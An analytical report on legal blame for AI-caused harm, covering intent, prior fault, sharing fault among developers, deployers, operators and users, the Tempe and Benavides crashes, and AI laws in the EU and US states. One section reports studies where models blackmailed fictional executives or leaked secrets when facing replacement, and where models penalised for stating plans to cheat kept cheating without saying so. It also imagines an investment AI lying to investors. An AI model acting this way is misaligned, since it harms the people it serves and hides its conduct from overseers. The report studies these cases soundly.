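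A deeper objection is that intention in this sense is too easy to have. A chess program intends to take your queen, but nobody thinks it could deserve punishment. Hart thought punishment requires that the wrongdoer had a fair chance to avoid wrongdoing, and passing a test about expected points doesn't show that a program had that chance.

This objection is a good reason not to blame the system, but the definitions are still useful for judging its makers. They help distinguish a malfunction from the successful pursuit of a goal. If the investor system lied because it pursued only signatures, investigators should find out who chose that goal and whether anybody asked what the system might do to achieve it.

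*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. A court could then find that the system's messages were deliberate lies while leaving open how much its developer is to blame.

### What a model's written reasoning shows

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and what they write can be almost enough to prove intent if an employee had written it. In a 2025 experiment that the Law Commission describes, Anthropic gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email and then told them that the company would replace them or had changed its objectives. Some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets to fictional competitors, even when explicitly instructed not to. Several first wrote that blackmail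 was unethical and then that it was their best option.

A model's reasoning is weaker evidence because it may not describe what produced the behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore poor evidence that nothing was wrong. Incriminating reasoning is more informative, especially when the model goes on to do what it wrote, but it shows only that the model was pursuing a goal, not that it understood right and wrong as a person does.

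Humans also give unreliable accounts of their motives, and the Law Commission notes the argument that people demand more transparency from AI than from one another. Courts deal with unreliable testimony by comparing it with what the person did. They could do the same with a model by checking whether its behaviour changes when the supposed goal is no longer at stake. Gervais and Nay rely on behavioural evidence more generally, including experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal and developed their own strategies.

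A model's reasoning may be most useful in court as evidence about the people responsible for it. If the investor system had written "false claims get more signatures" in its logs for a month, anyone who read the logs would have known what was happening. But a developer could train a model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, warns against this. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about them. If a company knew of this risk and trained its model that way anyway, it would have knowingly removed a way to detect misconduct, and a court should treat that as aggravating.

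### Treating the system's states as the company's

The law already attributes human states of mind to companies, which have none of their own. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would extend this to AI. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he argues that an algorithm can be part of a company's mind, just as some philosophers hold that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he proposes treating an algorithm's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it.

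On this approach, the investor company could be guilty of deceiving investors even though no employee knew about the lies. The main argument for it is fairness between companies. If a salesman had sent the messages, an American federal court could usually convict his employer too. Without this approach, a rival that used an AI system to send identical messages would escape conviction, although it had harmed its customers just as badly and had saved the salesman's wages.

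Weigend also thinks the law could in principle hold companies responsible for robots that they control and that operate for their benefit, including under criminal law in countries where companies can commit crimes. But he admits that corporate criminal liability is based more on practical crime prevention than on consistent theory, and he reports the common complaint that fines fall on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. That complaint is stronger for AI, because everyone who pays may have been unaware of the problem, whereas a salesman who lies at least knows he is lying.

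Attributing the system's intent to the company can justify a conviction, but it is a poor guide to the sentence. A company whose directors told the system to lie and a company whose system learned to lie by itself would both "intend" the deception. A court could still distinguish them using the American culpability score, which adds points for senior involvement. It would be a mistake to add those points in the second case merely because the system had an important role, since no human with senior authority used it to commit or tolerate the offence.

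### Punishing the system

One proposal is that if the system made the decision, the system should be punished. Gabriel Hallevy, the best-known supporter of this idea, argues that anything that meets all the requirements of an offence can be guilty of it, whether it is a human, a company or an AI. Weigend also cites a survey in which a fairly large share of people favoured punishing robots, although many of them knew that it wouldn't achieve the normal purposes of punishment.

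Abbott and Sarch think the strongest case for convicting an AI is what they call Hard AI Crime, where a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. Suppose two expert programmers separately write code for a driverless car, and their contributions interact so that the car starts deliberately driving into people in striped shirts. Neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen this, so neither is even negligent. Convicting the car's AI would express society's condemnation and might encourage the makers of other systems to be more careful.

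"Punishing Artificial Intelligence: Legal Fiction or Science Fiction" concludes that a coherent case for punishing AI exists but that the drawbacks are too great. A conviction could confuse people about what guilt means, hurt innocent people who depend on the system, and encourage claims that AI systems have legal rights as well as duties. Modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same with less harm.

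This conclusion is persuasive, and a simpler argument also supports it. Reprogramming or switching off a dangerous system is sensible whether or not anybody calls it punishment. Convicting the system would add only blame, and Weigend points out that today's robots can't connect an unpleasant consequence with something they did wrong. Companies can make that connection through their managers, but convicting the system could let those managers shift the blame onto it.

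Legal personality would let people sue or prosecute an AI system in its own name. The Law Commission says this might fill gaps in liability and encourage innovation, but one of its main reasons for caution is that personality could also turn AI systems into "liability shields" for their developers. The system would also need its own money, or a judgment against it would be worthless. The Commission doesn't recommend for or against legal personality, and doubts that any current system is advanced enough for it.

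Shruti Rajagopalan, whose paper is excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling AI agents. For two thousand years the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any such human, and making it a legal person wouldn't provide one.

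### Does autonomy reduce the maker's blame?

Even if only humans can be blamed, they can still plead that the system acted by itself. The argument is that we blame people less for what they couldn't control, and the more autonomous a system is, the less its maker controls at the moment of harm. So the maker of a highly autonomous system should be less to blame than the maker of a simple tool.

The reply is that this argument overlooks the developer's earlier choice to release the system. In 1955 Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure while driving in Buffalo, New York, and his car killed four children. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew he might have one and had chosen to drive alone. The state's highest court held in *People v. Decina* (1956) that he could be criminally liable for that choice. Lawyers call this prior fault. By the same reasoning, a developer that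 knows its system is unpredictable makes the culpable choice when it releases the system.

Prior fault defeats the simplest version of the plea, just as Knoller couldn't excuse herself by saying that the dogs had decided to attack. But if knowing that a system is unpredictable were enough to establish prior fault, every release would be culpable, because every developer knows this about its models. Careful developers would then be as guilty as careless ones.

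The Law Commission's example of a household robot shows how the law of negligence avoids this result. The makers designed the robot to avoid hurting people and tested it rigorously, but it injures a baby while cleaning. Nobody knows whether it mistook the baby for rubbish or worked out that the house would stay cleaner without the baby. It wouldn't help the makers to say that they never foresaw this, because the law requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, even if it is very unlikely. A robot that moves around a house could obviously hurt a baby somehow. As the Commission puts it, with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". The makers would have a better defence if they had taken all reasonable precautions, because then they wouldn't have been negligent.

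The culpable choice is to release an unpredictable system without good enough reasons or precautions. How culpable it is depends on how much damage the system could do unsupervised, how quickly somebody could stop it, and why its makers gave it so much freedom. Suppose one investment company lets its system send messages only after a six-month trial, and has a lawyer check one message in twenty. Another gets rid of its human reviewers because they cost too much. If both systems start lying, both companies can truthfully say that nobody told the systems to lie. Only the first company deserves leniency, because of the trial and the checks. The second gave up control to save money, so its lack of control is hardly a reason for leniency.

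Prior fault can show that a developer was reckless about releasing a system, but not that the developer intended what the system did. Decina's choice to drive didn't make him a deliberate killer. If a human employee commits a fraud, a court can give the employee most of the blame and the employer some of it. When an AI system does the same thing, it would be unfair to give the company the employee's share as well, because the company's own conduct is no worse than it would have been with a human fraudster.

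Some of the responsibility gap should therefore stay open. The Law Commission observes that nobody is liable for plenty of harm already, and that a gap matters only if it defeats the purpose of the relevant law. Different laws have different purposes. A victim needs compensation whether or not anyone was to blame. That is a good argument for strict liability to pay it, but it doesn't justify calling a careless developer a fraudster.

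### California's AB 316

California has banned one version of the autonomy plea in civil cases. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

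The ban was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which the defence had succeeded, but described one attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the discount for bereaved passengers afterwards. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

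AB 316 leaves defendants other arguments. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final version, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The makers of the household robot couldn't argue that they owe nothing because the robot acted by itself, but they could argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, which may lead a jury to nearly the same result. The person suing must still prove every part of the claim, including negligence if the claim requires it.

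The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) makes clear that the ban covers only civil actions, so a criminal defendant could still argue that a system acted autonomously. Even in civil cases, AB 316 doesn't establish the state of mind required for punitive damages. California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, and a company generally has to pay them only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the misconduct or approved it. An investor who lost money to the lying AI system couldn't meet that test by proving that the system intended to deceive. The company could presumably still show that its officers knew nothing about the lies, since that is evidence about their state of mind rather than a claim that the AI alone caused the harm.

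## How should blame be divided among developer, deployer, operator and user?

California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI system for harm, but the company can still blame other parties. After an AI incident, these usually include the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built a product on it, the operator who was supposed to monitor it, and the user who typed the request. Courts have two ways of dividing responsibility among them, and an answer that is right under one can be badly wrong under the other.

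### Shares of fault and individual guilt

In an American civil case, the jury often splits fault into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a driver with worn brakes hits a cyclist, who loses $100,000. If the jury puts 70% of the fault on the driver and 30% on the garage that approved the brakes, the garage owes $30,000. Some states let the cyclist collect the whole sum from either of them and leave the two to divide the cost between themselves. Because the total is fixed, the jury can reduce the driver's share only by increasing someone else's.

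Criminal blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among those involved. If two lifeguards are both looking at their phones while a child drowns, neither is less careless because the other is too. A court would judge each by what she knew and did, and could convict both, one or neither.

One person's conduct can reduce another's guilt, but only by changing what the other knew or could do. If one lifeguard tells another that the pool is closed, the second has a good reason to look away. The second lifeguard's excuse is just as good if the first made an innocent mistake about the closing time, so it doesn't depend on shifting blame to the first.

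Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, list the "problem of many hands" among the reasons why criminal negligence is poorly suited to AI. Suppose ten suppliers each carelessly prepare a dataset for a medical system, and a jury assigns each of them 10% of the fault. That is a fair way to divide the damages, but it doesn't mean each supplier was only a tenth as careless as a single supplier would have been. A regulator who set fines that way would reward companies for spreading the work among more suppliers.

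### How sentencing treats role

Sentencing judges compare offenders, but they don't divide blame among them. Section 3B1.2 of the US Sentencing Guidelines lowers the offence level, a number that helps set the sentencing range, by four for a "minimal" participant in a crime, two for a "minor" one and three for someone in between. For a first offender at level 24, a four-level cut lowers the range from 51–63 months in prison to 33–41. A companion rule adds two to four levels for people who led or managed the crime.

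To get the reduction, defendants must show that they were "substantially less culpable than the average participant". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Aggravating and Mitigating Role Adjustments* (2026) sets out five factors for the court to consider:

- how well the defendant understood the scope and structure of the crime;
- how far the defendant helped to plan it;
- how much authority the defendant had over decisions;
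- what the defendant did, and with how much discretion;
- how much the defendant stood to gain.

A defendant whose part in a crime was indispensable can still qualify for a lighter sentence. This rule is useful for AI because nearly every contribution to an AI incident is indispensable. The product depends on the model and the output depends on the request, but these facts are little help in deciding who was to blame.

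English guidelines grade an offender's role more directly. The Sentencing Council's *Fraud* guideline treats a leading role in a group fraud as a sign of high culpability, a significant role as medium and a peripheral role as lesser. For a fraud of about £1 million, the starting points are seven, five and three years in prison. The drug guidelines rely on role so heavily that, according to the barristers' chambers No5 (2024), it can lead to "massive differences in sentence". Two equal ringleaders can both be in the top category, because an English court doesn't measure offenders against the group's average.

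The fraud guideline also treats "blame wrongly placed on others" as an aggravating factor. A developer would likewise deserve harsher judgment if it publicly blamed the night operator while its own logs indicated a fault in the model.

The American rule counts only criminally responsible people as participants, a flaw that would matter in AI cases. In one case, a lawyer wrote to federal investigators passing on his client's lies, apparently without knowing they were lies, and the court sensibly left him out of the count. But if a company's bad design makes it very likely that an operator will fail, and no crime fits what the company did, the operator may be the only offender. She would then get no reduction for her role, because there would be no average participant to compare her with. A judge who borrows the rule for AI incidents should compare the operator with everyone who contributed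 through some fault, whether or not a prosecutor could charge them.

### Four questions

The five federal factors suit a conspiracy, in which everyone has joined the same plan. The parties to an AI incident mostly share no plan and may never have met, so it is more useful to ask who could foresee the harm, who could prevent it, who knew of warnings and who profited.

Bo (2022), in *Are programmers in or 'out of' control?*, proposes judging the programmers of driverless cars and autonomous weapons by whether they could understand and anticipate the risk, and whether dealing with it was part of their job. If an outside firm wrongly labels the pictures that teach a car to recognise pedestrians, Bo thinks the programmer arguably couldn't have foreseen a resulting accident. That seems right if the programmer had checked a sample of the labels, but much less so if nobody had checked any.

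A party's power to prevent harm depends on how difficult prevention is and how much time the party has, as well as on what it controls. A developer may be able to fix a fault for every customer at once, months before anyone gets hurt, whereas an operator may have four seconds to react. A party that had an easy fix and plenty of time is more to blame than one that would have needed perfect reflexes.

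Knowing about a warning can raise a party's culpability from negligence to recklessness. Passing a warning on reduces the sender's blame and increases the blame of a recipient who does nothing. Blame should not shift in this way if the recipient was unlikely to see the warning, for example because it was on page 60 of a manual.

Profit is the weakest of the four, because everybody in the chain normally and legitimately expects to make money. It counts when somebody made extra money from what caused the harm, for example by leaving out a safety check. Having had no stake can also count in a person's favour. Under the federal guideline, courts should consider a reduction for somebody who is "simply being paid to perform certain tasks".

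### One night at a clinic

One example involves the clinic's booking assistant from the start of this report. At eleven at night, a patient types that his chest has felt tight since dinner and asks for an appointment. The assistant offers him one on Thursday. At three in the morning he has a heart attack, which he survives with permanent damage.

| | Could it foresee the harm? | Could it prevent the harm? | Did it know of warnings? | Did it profit from the risk? |
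|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (developer) | Yes, its tests showed that the model misses some emergencies | Partly, by more training | Yes, and it told its customers clearly | No |
| Software firm (deployer) | Yes, it was selling to clinics | Easily, with a filter for urgent symptoms | Yes, it read the laboratory's warning | Yes, it left out the filter because false alarms cost it sales |
| Night manager (operator) | Hardly, she thought the assistant only handled bookings | Hardly, she had sixty conversations on her screen | No, nobody told her | No |
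| Patient (user) | Partly, but he thought it was indigestion | Yes, by calling an ambulance | He saw a small notice saying "not for emergencies" | No |

The software firm is by far the most to blame. It knew of a specific danger to patients and left out a cheap fix to sell more, which looks like recklessness. The laboratory did most of what anyone could ask, though it would be more to blame if it knew its customers were ignoring the warning. The night manager deserves hardly any blame, but she would deserve more if she had silenced an alert to watch a film. The patient was careless only about his own health, which might reduce his compensation but doesn't make anyone else less careless.

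A civil jury might give the firm 60% of the fault, the laboratory 20%, the patient 15% and the manager 5%. Suppose it then emerges that the clinic had ignored an order from inspectors to keep a nurse on duty at night. The jury might give the clinic 30%, which has to come out of the other shares, so the firm's might fall to 40%. The firm should then pay less compensation, but any fine meant to punish it should stay the same, because what it knew and did hasn't changed.

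If the laboratory had instead hidden its test results, the firm would be less culpable and would bear a smaller share of the blame, because it would have been at most negligent about a danger nobody had told it about.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the operator, and Uber was both developer and deployer.

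The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as other things including a bicycle, and never identified her as crossing the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. To avoid needless emergency stops, Uber had built in a one-second delay before the car reacted to an imminent collision, and had disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever the Uber software was driving. Some months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

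The Board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

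Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Uber in March 2019. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was at fault because watching the road was her job and she wasn't doing it, and nothing Uber did changes that. But Uber does at least as badly on the four questions. It could foresee that someone alone in a self-driving car would stop paying attention, and it could have kept the second crew member. It also had months to think about this, whereas Vasquez's lapses lasted seconds at a time. The prosecutors may have been right that Arizona had no crime to fit what Uber did. Still, the only person convicted had no say in how the car worked. Bo sees the case as typical of a tendency to hold the users of autonomous vehicles responsible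 rather than the programmers.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in a complicated automated system the nearest human can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on control-room staff whose instruments had misled them. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised for.

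Vasquez fits the description only partly. Elish is mainly concerned with people who had little control over what happened, and the Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Elish's idea is best understood as a warning not to stop investigating at the first person you find, and it doesn't show that the operator is innocent.

A useful test is whether an ordinary, attentive person in the operator's place would have prevented the harm. Such a person probably would have in Tempe, but not at the clinic, because nobody can follow sixty conversations at once. The test is still slightly too lenient on companies, since ordinary people don't stay attentive for hours while a machine does the work. Giannini and Kwik argue that requiring permanent human oversight conflicts with what is known about human cognition, and often cancels out the benefit of automation. If a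 company's only safeguard is a person doing something people are bad at, the company should expect it to fail, and relying on it counts against the company whatever the operator did.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

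McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it didn't block use on unsuitable roads, had no camera to check that the driver was watching, and didn't brake automatically for obstacles outside the car's lane. Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone was to blame. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

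In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla owed another $19.5 million to Benavides's estate. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

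The award used both ways of dividing responsibility. Compensation was divided by share of fault, while the punitive damages were a judgment on Tesla alone. A company can bear a minority of the fault for an accident and still have behaved terribly. If McGee, the driver, had been drunk as well as distracted, his share would have gone up and Tesla's would have gone down, although Tesla would have designed the same car. The Washington Legal Foundation's lawyer conflates share of fault with how badly a company behaved in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), arguing that punitive damages are meant to punish wrongdoing and that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible".

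Tesla's better argument is about its own conduct. Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter", and Tesla says its car met or exceeded every industry standard and came with extensive warnings. But the law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains that the claim for punitive damages rested on Tesla's marketing, which allegedly suggested that Autopilot could do more than it safely could. If the marketing did encourage drivers to trust the system too much, Tesla could partly have foreseen McGee's inattention.

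Shares of fault could still affect the punishment indirectly. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation, which is what remains after subtracting McGee's share. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. If the jury had given Tesla only 10% of the fault, the limit would have been about $39 million. Even if Florida's statute requires this limit, it is a poor way to measure culpability, because a company's maximum penalty would fall whenever its customer behaved worse.

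In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups make a different complaint, that punishing a manufacturer for offering one new safety technology without several others will discourage it from offering any. This is a serious worry about the size of awards but a weaker argument about blame, because a feature that tempts drivers to look away creates a danger that a car without it doesn't have.

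### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain has tried to settle some of these disputes before they arise. While an authorised self-driving car is driving itself, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats the person in the driving seat as a "user-in-charge" rather than a driver. If the car speeds or hits somebody, the user-in-charge generally commits no driving offence. This immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't in time, and it doesn't cover duties such as insuring the car. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the whole Act in effect in the second half of 2027.

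The Act also makes it a crime for the companies responsible for these cars to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, with heavier penalties if a related accident kills or seriously injures somebody. This puts criminal liability on the party most likely to have known about any warnings. But a company that tells the authorities about a danger doesn't commit this offence by carrying on, so the regulator has to read the information and act on it.

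Giannini and Kwik studied the British proposals before they became law, along with French and Singaporean ones, and found that all three tried to draw sharp lines between liability and immunity. They recommend experiments to check whether people can take over when the car signals them to. Without such evidence, a takeover request could become a new moral crumple zone, shifting blame to the passenger a few seconds before a crash.

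Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had immunity under this Act. It protects people only in cars that the authorities have approved to drive without a human watching, which excludes test cars with safety drivers and driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. Both deaths happened under these excluded arrangements, in which a person must keep watching a system that rarely needs correcting. The Act does at least restrict marketing that could make people think an ordinary car can drive itself.

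A similar immunity might work for other AI systems with a narrow job. A health regulator could approve a booking assistant to run unsupervised and protect the night manager from blame for what the assistant says. Regulators probably could not approve a general-purpose agent in the same way, because no test could cover everything people might ask it to do.

### Experiments on public blame

Jurors are ordinary people, so it matters how ordinary people divide blame between humans and machines. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the best-known experiments in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). Participants read about invented crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver had main control and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. This let the researchers swap the human and the machine while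 keeping the mistake the same.

Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, the machine got less of the blame. Awad and colleagues predicted that the public would react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and said that leaving safety standards to juries might not make the cars safe.

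*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews studies that described a human and an AI system doing the same thing. Participants typically blamed the human more but were willing to give the AI some of the blame. Gabriel Lima and colleagues found in 2020 and 2021 that people wanted to punish AI systems but mostly didn't want the systems to own anything that a court could take away. People may also act on the impulse to punish before they think about it. In a 2004 experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, participants gave up some of their own reward to punish a computer program that had divided a pot of money unfairly, and later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

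None of this shows who deserves blame. Awad's results suggest that people are inconsistent, but not whether they are too hard on the human or too easy on the machine. Participants in such studies read a short story, whereas the *Benavides* jurors sat through a trial. Those jurors put most of the fault on the human, as the experiments would predict, but they also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which is not a weak reaction. One verdict can't settle whether jurors generally react as the experiments predict.

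The experiments justify some care over procedure. Jurors could decide how badly each party behaved before they compare the parties, and they could hear about the developer's decisions in as much detail as what the operator did in the last few seconds. Ungless and colleagues point out that the law may lose legitimacy if it ignores what the public thinks. That risk is a good reason for courts to explain why they don't punish machines, but it hardly justifies punishing them.

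The willingness to blame AI is most dangerous when a jury divides fault into shares. If the jury in the clinic case gave the booking assistant 20% of the fault, the other parties' shares would total only 80%, and the patient could lose a fifth of his compensation because the assistant has no money. Judges should therefore let juries assign shares only to people and organisations.

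## Which mitigating factors are already written into AI law?

Courts and juries can borrow ideas about blame from older law when they judge an AI developer, but lawmakers have also begun to write these ideas into AI law. Under some of these laws, a developer commits a violation only if it was at fault. Others make a good safety process a full defence, or let it reduce the penalty.

The choice matters a great deal to a developer that tested its model but missed a flaw. If the law punishes only negligence, the authorities have to prove that the developer was careless, and its tests will make that difficult. If testing is a defence, the developer normally has to prove that it tested, and it either avoids the penalty entirely or gets no reduction. If testing is only a mitigating factor, the developer is still penalised, but even patchy tests can reduce the penalty.

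### The EU's list of factors

National authorities enforce most of the European Union's AI Act. Article 99(7) lists the factors they should consider when deciding whether to fine a company and how much. The table compares the factors most relevant to blame with their nearest equivalents in sentencing. The factors come from the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* and the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*.

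| Factor in Article 99(7) | Nearest equivalent in sentencing |
|---|---|
| Whether the infringement was intentional or negligent | The offender's state of mind |
| How responsible the company was, given its technical and organisational measures | The English assessment of a company's precautions |
| Whether the company reported the infringement itself | The American credit for self-reporting |
| Cooperation to remedy the infringement and limit its effects | Credit for cooperation |
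| Action to mitigate the harm to the people affected | Credit for repair |
| Money gained or losses avoided | The use of gain to set the base fine |

Authorities should also consider how serious the infringement was, how large the company is, and whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct.

The list in Article 99(7) assigns no weights to its factors. Prompt self-reporting takes five points off a company's score under the US Sentencing Guidelines, but under Article 99(7) it could count for a lot in one country and very little in another. The list also has only two grades of mental state, and recklessness doesn't fit neatly into either.

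Much of the wording of Article 99(7) of the EU AI Act comes from Article 83(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which regulators have applied since 2018. The GDPR also requires regulators to consider a company's previous infringements. Article 99(7) doesn't list those separately, but it lets authorities consider any other aggravating or mitigating factor.

Under the GDPR, a factor affecting the size of a fine has become a condition for imposing one. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR only if it infringed the law intentionally or negligently, though its managers need not have known about the infringement. The AI Act uses the same words, so courts may well read Article 99(7) the same way.

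The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, treats cooperation that the law already requires as neither mitigating nor aggravating. If AI authorities follow its example, a company that merely answers their questions will get no credit for it.

### Fines for general-purpose models

The European Commission itself can fine developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

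Article 101 expressly requires the Commission to find that a developer acted intentionally or negligently before fining it, but does not require proof of harm. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, giving the Commission misleading information, or refusing it access to a model. A developer that complied with the Act pays no fine under Article 101, even if its model contributed to a disaster.

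When the Commission sets the amount, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also consider any commitments the developer has made, including those in a code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act.

Article 101 does not specify whether such a commitment should raise or lower the fine. A developer that signed a code and followed all but one of its terms has a good case for a lower fine. A developer that signed the code and then ignored it arguably deserves a higher fine than one that never signed, because it gave people a false impression of its safety. Lowering the fine for the signature alone would reward developers that sign a code without following it.

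Article 101 doesn't list self-reporting, cooperation or help for victims as mitigating factors. The Commission could still consider them, since it must keep fines proportionate. But it is odd that the law lists more mitigating factors for a small firm importing a recruitment tool than for the developers of the world's most capable models.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for these cases, but not the size of fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It can also reopen a closed case if the developer breaks a binding commitment, such as a promise to fix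 the model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and can reach $1 million.

The law has no list of mitigating factors like the EU's, but it excuses a misleading statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for a developer that breaks its own framework through an honest mistake. That developer would have to rely on a court treating the mistake as less severe.

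SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that tests for nine dangers after promising to test for ten has broken its framework, while one that promises to test for only two and does so has followed its framework, even though it may be far more careless. A court assessing blame should therefore consider how demanding the framework was as well as whether the company followed it.

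New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company's record can raise the penalty. Both states require developers to report incidents, so failing to report is itself a violation, but neither law guarantees a lower penalty for reporting.

### Texas

Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, depends much more on intent. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. A developer that was merely careless about those dangers hasn't broken this rule, however much harm its system did.

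The law also has generous defences. The state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A company also has a defence if it discovered the violation through testing, including "red-team" testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. It also has a defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

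A company would normally know what it intended, so the Texas defence makes more sense for a large company, where one team might deliberately build a harmful feature and another find it by testing. The defence also deals with the problem that careful testing creates evidence against the developer, because the same tests can give the developer a complete defence.

However, a full defence is a generous reward for discovering a problem. Suppose two companies find the same harmful feature in testing, and one removes it that afternoon while the other leaves it in place for a month. The first deserves much more credit. A discount based on how each company responded would reflect that difference better than a defence based on how it found the problem.

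### Shields for developers who publish

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, reportedly proposed to shield developers from liability for the most serious harms if they hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Under those terms, a negligent developer that had published the reports would not have been liable for such harms.

The case for such a shield is that even a careful company can miss something, and the claims from a single disaster could bankrupt it. A clear rule would also give developers a reason to publish information that outsiders could check. But publishing a report is much cheaper than making a model safe, and a developer could publish an accurate description of a careless process.

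A more basic objection is that a shield from liability blocks compensation as well as punishment. Recklessness is a sensible threshold for punishing a developer, but negligence is normally enough for compensation. If a developer carelessly missed a flaw and its model shut down a region's hospitals, the families of patients who died could receive no compensation. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the shield only to punitive damages.

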